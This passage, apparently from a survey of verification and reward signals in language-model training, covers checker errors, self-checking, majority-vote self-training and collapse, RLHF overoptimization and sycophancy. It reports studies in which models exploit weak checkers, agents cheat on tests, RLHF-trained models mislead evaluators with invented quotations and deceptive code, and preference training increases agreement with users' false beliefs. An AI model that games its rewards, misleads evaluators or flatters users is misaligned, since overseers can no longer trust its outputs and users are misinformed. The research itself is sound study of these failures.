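
For selection, measuring p, T and F on some problems with known answers helps in deciding how to spend a budget. Iyengar's planning method takes these measurements, usually with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, then chooses the generator, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. Its best version came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Changing the generator requires new measurements.

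Reducing false negatives in training takes fairly little extra compute. A small model called TinyV gives a second opinion only on answers that a rule-based matcher rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. A similar combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. A more accurate checker doesn't always improve the trained model much. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard matcher, but using it for rewards added only 0.8 points.

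If developers know the error rates, they can correct the rewards by replacing each reward r with (r − F)/(T − F), which makes right answers worth 1 on average and wrong ones 0. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, an accepted answer earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. This correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, and it makes the rewards very erratic when J is small. With real checkers, such corrections gained between 1.2 and 6.7 points. They assume that errors don't depend on the content of the answer, and nobody has tested them against errors that a model can exploit.

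Developers can also train a judge to reject the empty or meaningless answers it used to accept. In ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search found other meaningless answers that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Repairing the checking program can be cheaper. An automatic process fixed 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60. Stricter checks on agents cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without making the agents less successful.

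Another approach is to skip training updates when the checker's verdict is doubtful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, used a second verifier to check borderline cases and dropped those on which the two verifiers disagreed. On school mathematics problems, about 7% of the remaining updates pushed the model in the wrong direction, 2.6 percentage points fewer than when they kept the same number at random. Checking took 1.16 times as many resources as before, and the method kept only 41% of the proposed updates.

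Using a perfect checker occasionally can also keep a training run from failing. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, models that would have stopped improving early kept learning, though more slowly. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct sums.

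## When the model checks itself

When a language model checks its own answers, nobody has to supply known answers, write tests or translate proofs, and the check works on any question the model can read. But the checker was trained on the same text as the generator, so it may well make the same mistakes.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a checker's usefulness by how much a model's average score rises when the checker filters its answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

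gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average score by the true standard. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for answers above a pass mark and 0 for the rest. The generator with its answers reweighted in this way is f[w(û_g)]. When a model checks itself, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are right (0.45/(0.45 + 0.30)), compared with 50% of all its answers, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model accepted 90% of its wrong answers too, the gap would be zero.

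Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models of many sizes, using 128 answers to each question. In mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every method of checking, although they got some answers right. Medium and large models had one when they wrote out their reasoning before judging. The same model also made partly different mistakes under two kinds of check. For one small model, the gap was 5.3 points with one check, 2.8 with the other, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

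A problem can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, since it only takes reading along the rows, columns and blocks. Yet on four-by-four sudokus, only the largest models improved by filtering their own answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing.

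Rechecking may help little with factual questions, because a model that doesn't know who won an election can't work it out by looking at its answer again. On 3,610 factual questions, the gap stayed below one point, even for a model that got 41% of them right.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them, though more training usually closed the gap. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

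The researchers also trained the models on text that changed the answers to some factual questions. The models began producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones, because nothing in the new text marked the old answers as wrong. A model in this state can't judge for itself which answer is out of date.

Commercial models also recognise some facts better than they recall them. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between recall and recognition.

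This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which the models already found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. GPT-5.4 could probably help two friends who remember a score differently, but it may be much worse at catching its own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could use this ability to improve their own answers.

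### Self-critique and outside checkers

A simple way to use a model's judgment is to ask it to criticise its answer and try again. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tried this with GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Overall, performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticised its own answers, and rose substantially when a sound outside program checked them. Most of the gain remained when GPT-4 was told to try again after a rejection but given no detailed comments.

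In graph colouring, the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the two ends of each line, but GPT-4 couldn't do this reliably. A critic that accepted and rejected answers at random would only trigger new attempts, which should be about as good as the first. A collapse in performance therefore suggests that the critic rejected right answers more readily than wrong ones, or that its comments made later attempts worse.

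*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argues for a general design in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of outside checkers tests it. One checker might test whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and another whether the plan stays within a budget. The model revises the plan until every checker accepts it. Only the checkers guarantee that the final plan is correct.

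Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) challenged the first half of that title in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*. Their method, AoT+, gives the model worked examples of a search, including wrong turns, and has it restate the current situation regularly so it doesn't lose track. The model then searches within a single answer, without an outside checker. On standard planning tests such as Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, AoT+ beat earlier methods and the human baseline. GPT-4's failures at self-critique were therefore partly due to prompting. But AoT+ doesn't guarantee a correct plan, so a user who needs one still has to check the result.

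Later models, such as R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2, learned to check themselves in training. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before Lean checked it, so their own judgment, with some steering from staff, must have been good enough to guide a very hard search. Some language models can now usefully criticise their own reasoning.

However, R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2 learned this skill with outside help, from known answers or experts' grades. The skill also remains uneven. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents missed many of their own mistakes. The case for LLM-Modulo now rests mainly on guarantees, because a good self-critic reduces the number of outside checks needed during a search but can't certify the result.

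### Training on a majority vote

If a model's judgment carries some information, developers can use it as a reward. The most common method is to sample many answers to a question, treat the most frequent one as correct and reward the answers that match it.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, 35% give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. With enough votes the right answer wins, and training makes it more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that an idealised round of training changes the leading answer's share p to

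p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous model. If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the leading answer. The table shows what happens to the right answer when it starts in the lead, and when the two shares are reversed.

| Rounds of training | Right answer starts ahead, 40% to 35% | Right answer starts behind, 35% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
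| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

So a small difference at the start decides whether the model ends up nearly always right or nearly always wrong. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share.

This is called sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops it into a theory of self-training and studies a reward based on the probability that a model assigns to its whole answer. Such training can make a model more reliable on questions it already gets right some of the time. In the first column, the model learns to produce in one attempt an answer that it could previously find only by taking a vote among several attempts. But the votes come from the model itself, so they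 add no outside information about which answer is right.

Real votes also involve luck. With 64 samples, an answer with a 40% share beats one with a 35% share only about two times in three, and with 1,000 samples about 97% of the time. More votes make the result more predictable, but they don't help if the wrong answer is more common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. By its bound, the majority of 257 votes is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, and at least 99.4% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time.

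A right answer can also lose its lead during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that monitors for this by tracking how dominant each problem's leading answer is and how often that answer changes. Both can be measured without knowing the true answer, but they can't reveal a wrong answer that has led all along.

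Training on votes can work surprisingly well in practice. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on each test's problems without using the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, but fell slightly on GPQA's science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The Qwen model also improved a lot with random rewards, so its results may overstate the value of voting. Llama-3.1-8B, which had probably memorized much less of MATH-500, improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on that test.

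### Why wrong votes can still help

Training raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training had only moved the model towards its existing majority answer on each question, because wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

One suggested explanation is that many of the rewards are correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 4 and a model's eight answers are 7, 7, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3 and 4. The vote picks 7, so the three 7s are wrongly rewarded and the 4 is wrongly denied a reward. The other four answers are wrong and rightly earn nothing, so half of the rewards are correct. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts such rewards into a model's prompt instead of changing its parameters, reports that on the 2024 AIME only 16.6% of the majority answers were correct, but 71.7% of the rewards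 were.

Despite that figure, training in the example would make 7 more likely and 4 less likely, because the only rewarded answers are wrong. The number of correct rewards therefore can't explain how the majority answer changes from wrong to right.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. A training step combines the updates from many questions and applies them to the same parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, almost all the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions' updates, and less than 1% came from its own. So a wrong vote does little harm by itself, and the harm from many wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction.

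Errors that are unrelated from one question to the next largely cancel out when the updates are added together. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the sum of the errors grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of questions in a batch therefore halves the error relative to the useful part.

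Wilson and colleagues measured this by computing what the update would be with different rewards for the same answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column gives the estimated cosine of the angle between each update and the one from true labels. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

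| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with errors based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with more errors based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

In the length-based errors, the checker rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. These errors did far more damage than the same number of random errors because they pushed the answers to every question in a similar direction, much like the exploitable errors in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

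This also explains how a majority answer can change from wrong to right. In the first training batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions with both right and wrong answers. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those. On hard problems outside the training set, 13 of 66 wrong majorities had become right after 20 steps, and 3 of 68 right ones had become wrong.

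True labels still produced a better model. Training on votes for 20 steps raised the majority answer's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after 20 steps on true labels. Doubling the number of questions per batch didn't close the gap in a shorter comparison, so votes and labels can move a model in the same direction at each step and still produce different models.

### Rise and collapse

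Longer training on a model's own judgment usually ends up lowering its accuracy. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five self-generated rewards. One was majority voting, and the other four rewarded the model in different ways for being confident in the text it wrote. With every reward, accuracy rose at first and later fell. Training on votes initially did as well as training on true labels, but then the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped. Careful tuning delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it.

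The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every extra token lowers that product, so the model's answers became much too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated phrases are easy to predict. With majority voting, performance declined more gradually.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases it only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. How soon a model collapses therefore depends heavily on how well its confidence matches its correctness at the start. With majority voting, almost all of a Llama base model's rewards were wrong by step 40, and almost all of a Qwen base model's were wrong by step 200. For a Qwen model that had already learned from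 DeepSeek-R1's solutions, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout the run, so not every model collapses within the length of these experiments.

Over 600 steps, training remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers but still improved on the AIME and another contest. The researchers think that with so few problems, the model memorises particular answers without changing much else. Voting may therefore work better for adapting a model to a small set of problems than for open-ended training.

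Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains in more detail why the number of problems matters. Suppose the model leans towards answer A on half of the problems and towards B on the other half. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others move the model towards the same answer on every problem. With N problems, the parameters for each one receive only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to settle. Every problem updates the shared parameters. If chance tilts them slightly towards A, more votes go to A, which increases the tilt. If this continues long enough, the model switches to A even on the problems where it leaned towards B.

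In a simplified model with two possible answers, the collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

problems. Here δ is the size of the initial chance tilt and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. F(a) is how hard training pushes a problem with initial confidence a towards its leading answer, and F* is the largest that push can be. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. With three votes per question, problems stop amplifying the tilt once about 79% of their answers agree, so a model that starts out more confident than this doesn't collapse in the theory.

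Ding tested the idea by training a small neural network to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but weaker evidence for language models. Even in the small network, predictions made before training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A reward for keeping the answers balanced between the two options stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

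Ding's theory fits Wilson and colleagues' results better than it may seem to. They found almost no common direction in the errors of a single batch, but over nine steps the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. A shared error too small to matter in a short run could become serious in a long one. Their advice to use fresh and varied problems may also have a drawback, since the theory predicts more risk when each problem comes up rarely and stays undecided for longer.

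### Models that invent their own tasks

A model can also write the problems it trains on. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two systems from 2025, do this without human-written problems or answers, but they check solutions differently.

In R-Zero, one model proposes questions and another solves them, then trains on its own majority votes. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. This keeps the questions at the right difficulty for the solver, but majority votes are also least trustworthy on these questions. If half of the solver's answers agree, they may agree on the right answer or on a common mistake. The proposer may also write a question with no correct answer, and the solver will still train on whichever answer wins the vote.

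Absolute Zero has the model write its own programming tasks and runs the code to find the answers. For example, the model might write a program that adds up the distinct numbers in a list, then choose the input 3, 3, 5. Running the program gives 8. If the model later predicts 11 in every attempt, it earns no reward even though its answers agree, because each one is checked against the program's output.

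Running code establishes only what a program does with a given input, not whether the task is worth learning or whether the skill will carry over to an argument in words. But each run gives the system new information, and the check doesn't get worse as the model changes.

He and colleagues also tested a case between the two, in which a model checks its own solutions to an easily checked task, the number game Countdown, and its verdict serves as the reward. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate as the model found weaknesses in its own checking, but they later recovered while the true success rate kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. So self-checking can support training when the model is able to do the check, but the result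 may depend on details as small as the prompt's wording.

### A few true labels

When code can't check the answers, developers can pay for some true labels and use votes for the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, looked for the labels that help most. They compared the advantages GRPO would give a group of answers under the vote with those it would give under the true label. The further apart the two sets of advantages are, the more the true label helps.

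Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong number. If the other three are right, the vote reverses the sign of every advantage, and the distance between the vote's advantages and the true label's is about 5.7. If the other three are wrong too, the true label would give every answer an advantage of zero, and the distance is about 2.8. A true label is therefore most useful when the model finds the right answer but more of its answers agree on a wrong one.

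Developers can't compute this distance before they have the label, so Wang and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate it. Their method, CARE, accepts the votes that look most reliable, gets labels for the doubtful problems where a label should help most, and drops the other doubtful problems. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with labels for 20% of the problems.

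| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% labelled, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Best 20% labelled, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of the problems was no better than using votes alone, and training still collapsed. CARE kept training stable and came within one to four points of full labelling. Well-chosen labels explain only part of CARE's advantage. In the third row, Wang and colleagues used the true answers to pick the most valuable labels, which nobody could do in practice. The result was still worse than CARE's because the remaining wrong votes stayed in training. Dropping doubtful problems evidently matters as much as choosing the right ones to label. Even with randomly chosen labels,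 the models did better when trained on the labelled 20% alone than when also trained on votes for the other 80%.

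## Human approval as the check

No program can check whether a summary is useful or advice is sensible, and taking a majority vote among a model's own answers adds no outside information. People can at least give an opinion, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those opinions to compute rewards for far more answers than anyone could read.

### From comparisons to a trained model

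Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training a base model on example prompts and answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the RLHF that follows as three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

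The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers y and y′ the scores r(y) and r(y′), the predicted chance that a person prefers y is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probability that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance.

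The third step maximises

(average of r(y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and π for the trained model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The best possible model by this measure gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

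where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and 60% of people prefer the first. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer's score is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.405. After training, the odds in its favour are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer about 98% of the time. If β were 1, the split would be 60 to 40, matching people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Real training only approximates the best possible model, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

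Turning a small majority into near certainty works like a majority vote among the raters, so it is useful if they disagree because of careless mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is probably noise. But if 60% of people prefer a wrong answer, its probability ends up at 98%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common variant, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best possible model is the same with either method, so the example applies to DPO too.

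### Less variety and too much confidence

A system that searches by sampling needs its attempts to differ. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem. Of the solutions that people preferred in training, 60% used classical constructions and 40% used coordinates, but only coordinates will solve this problem. Suppose the starting model uses each method half the time, and one in ten attempts with coordinates succeeds. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%. If RLHF cuts the share of attempts with coordinates to 1.7%, that chance falls to about 16%, even with a perfect checker.

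RLHF can also damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

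Systems that sample many answers often use agreement among them as a sign of confidence, for example to decide when to stop sampling or which questions to send to a person. If only 60% of the answers agree, the result is in doubt. After RLHF, 98% may agree, even though their shared answer is no more likely to be right. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF-trained version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. Many samples from one wording may therefore agree on an answer that would change if the question were reworded.

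Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty, in which a single number, β, controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. Their method gives variety a separate weight, α. In the example with two answers, the odds become 1.5^(1/α), so an α of 0.2 gives a split of about 88 to 12. Models trained this way solved more hard mathematics problems when given repeated attempts and were better calibrated.

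*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the collapse comes from maximising expected reward itself. This seems the more basic cause, because without a penalty the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. At the usual settings, the penalty slows the collapse only slightly. Preference training isn't always the main cause of lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model and found that one lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and the other in DPO.

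### Optimising against a reward model for too long

A reward model only predicts what people would prefer, so the answers it scores highest may not be the ones people would like best. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far predicted and actual preferences diverge. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one, whose scores they treated as correct.

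Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. When the system generated n answers and picked the one that the small model scored highest, the true score followed

R = d(a − b·d),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·log d).

Here *a* sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. Both depend on the reward model's size and on how many comparisons it learned from.

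Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it is about 7% below its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the true score using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

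Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the reward model's score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real, so the true value keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For the true value to fall, the errors must favour worse answers among those that score highest, much like the exploitable checker errors that ruined models trained on arithmetic. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a flawed reward model doesn't always produce a rise and fall. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

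Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

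More comparisons let developers optimise further, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

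This formula fit their results well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though a plain logarithm fit about equally well for the smallest reward model. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a large reward model supplied the preferences, and real people may be less consistent than such a model.

### How firmly people hold their preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

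This suggests that people often hold these preferences loosely. It doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because ordinary rating tasks don't swap the answers. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time.

Standard tests can miss the effect of unreliable labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a real dataset, a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half of the labels left them with no information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was then no better than picking at random. The top score still rose as the number of answers grew. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs did much more damage than reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs, and people's choices are probably least stable on close pairs.

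### Persuasive wrong answers

People also have trouble judging difficult answers quickly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes this worse. In one task, a model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs.

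The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows, as percentages, how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted wrong answers on problems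 that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, but correctness hardly changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

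*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with this experiment. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The language model received only the beginning of the passage during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model trained under these conditions can learn to write answers that sound right, but not to answer correctly.

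They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

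Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. In programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs could have at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators often can't check everything.

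If so, the experiment gives reason to worry about judges who can't consult the facts, but it is weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed judges. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

### How preference training can increase sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes it more common. Take a question in which the user states a false belief, and let q be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. In the best possible model under RLHF, this share changes by

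q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose agreeing answers always score 0.1 higher than correcting ones, which means people prefer them 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterward. A model that almost never agreed with it before training will change very little, because q is close to zero.

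Weak optimisation makes either agreeing or correcting answers more common, depending only on which have the higher average score. If optimisation is strong, a few answers with very high scores can reverse this effect.

The difference in scores comes from people's choices, but a simple count of those choices can be misleading. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, P is the chance that people prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the choices exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when the mean of log(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs is positive. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The mean is then negative, so the correcting answers score higher on average, even though people usually prefer them in only one of the ten pairs.

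Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in public reward models by having a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

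Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is β·log(m₁/m₀), which is exactly 0.1 in the example with a gap of 0.1. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but don't test it in training.

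### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

This theory explains how preferences can strengthen existing sycophancy, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied this question in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first of their three tests measures how often a model switches from a correct answer in mathematics or medicine to a wrong one when a user objects. The second measures how often the model sides with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third measures flattery and evasion in personal advice. The table gives the scores in percent.

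| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
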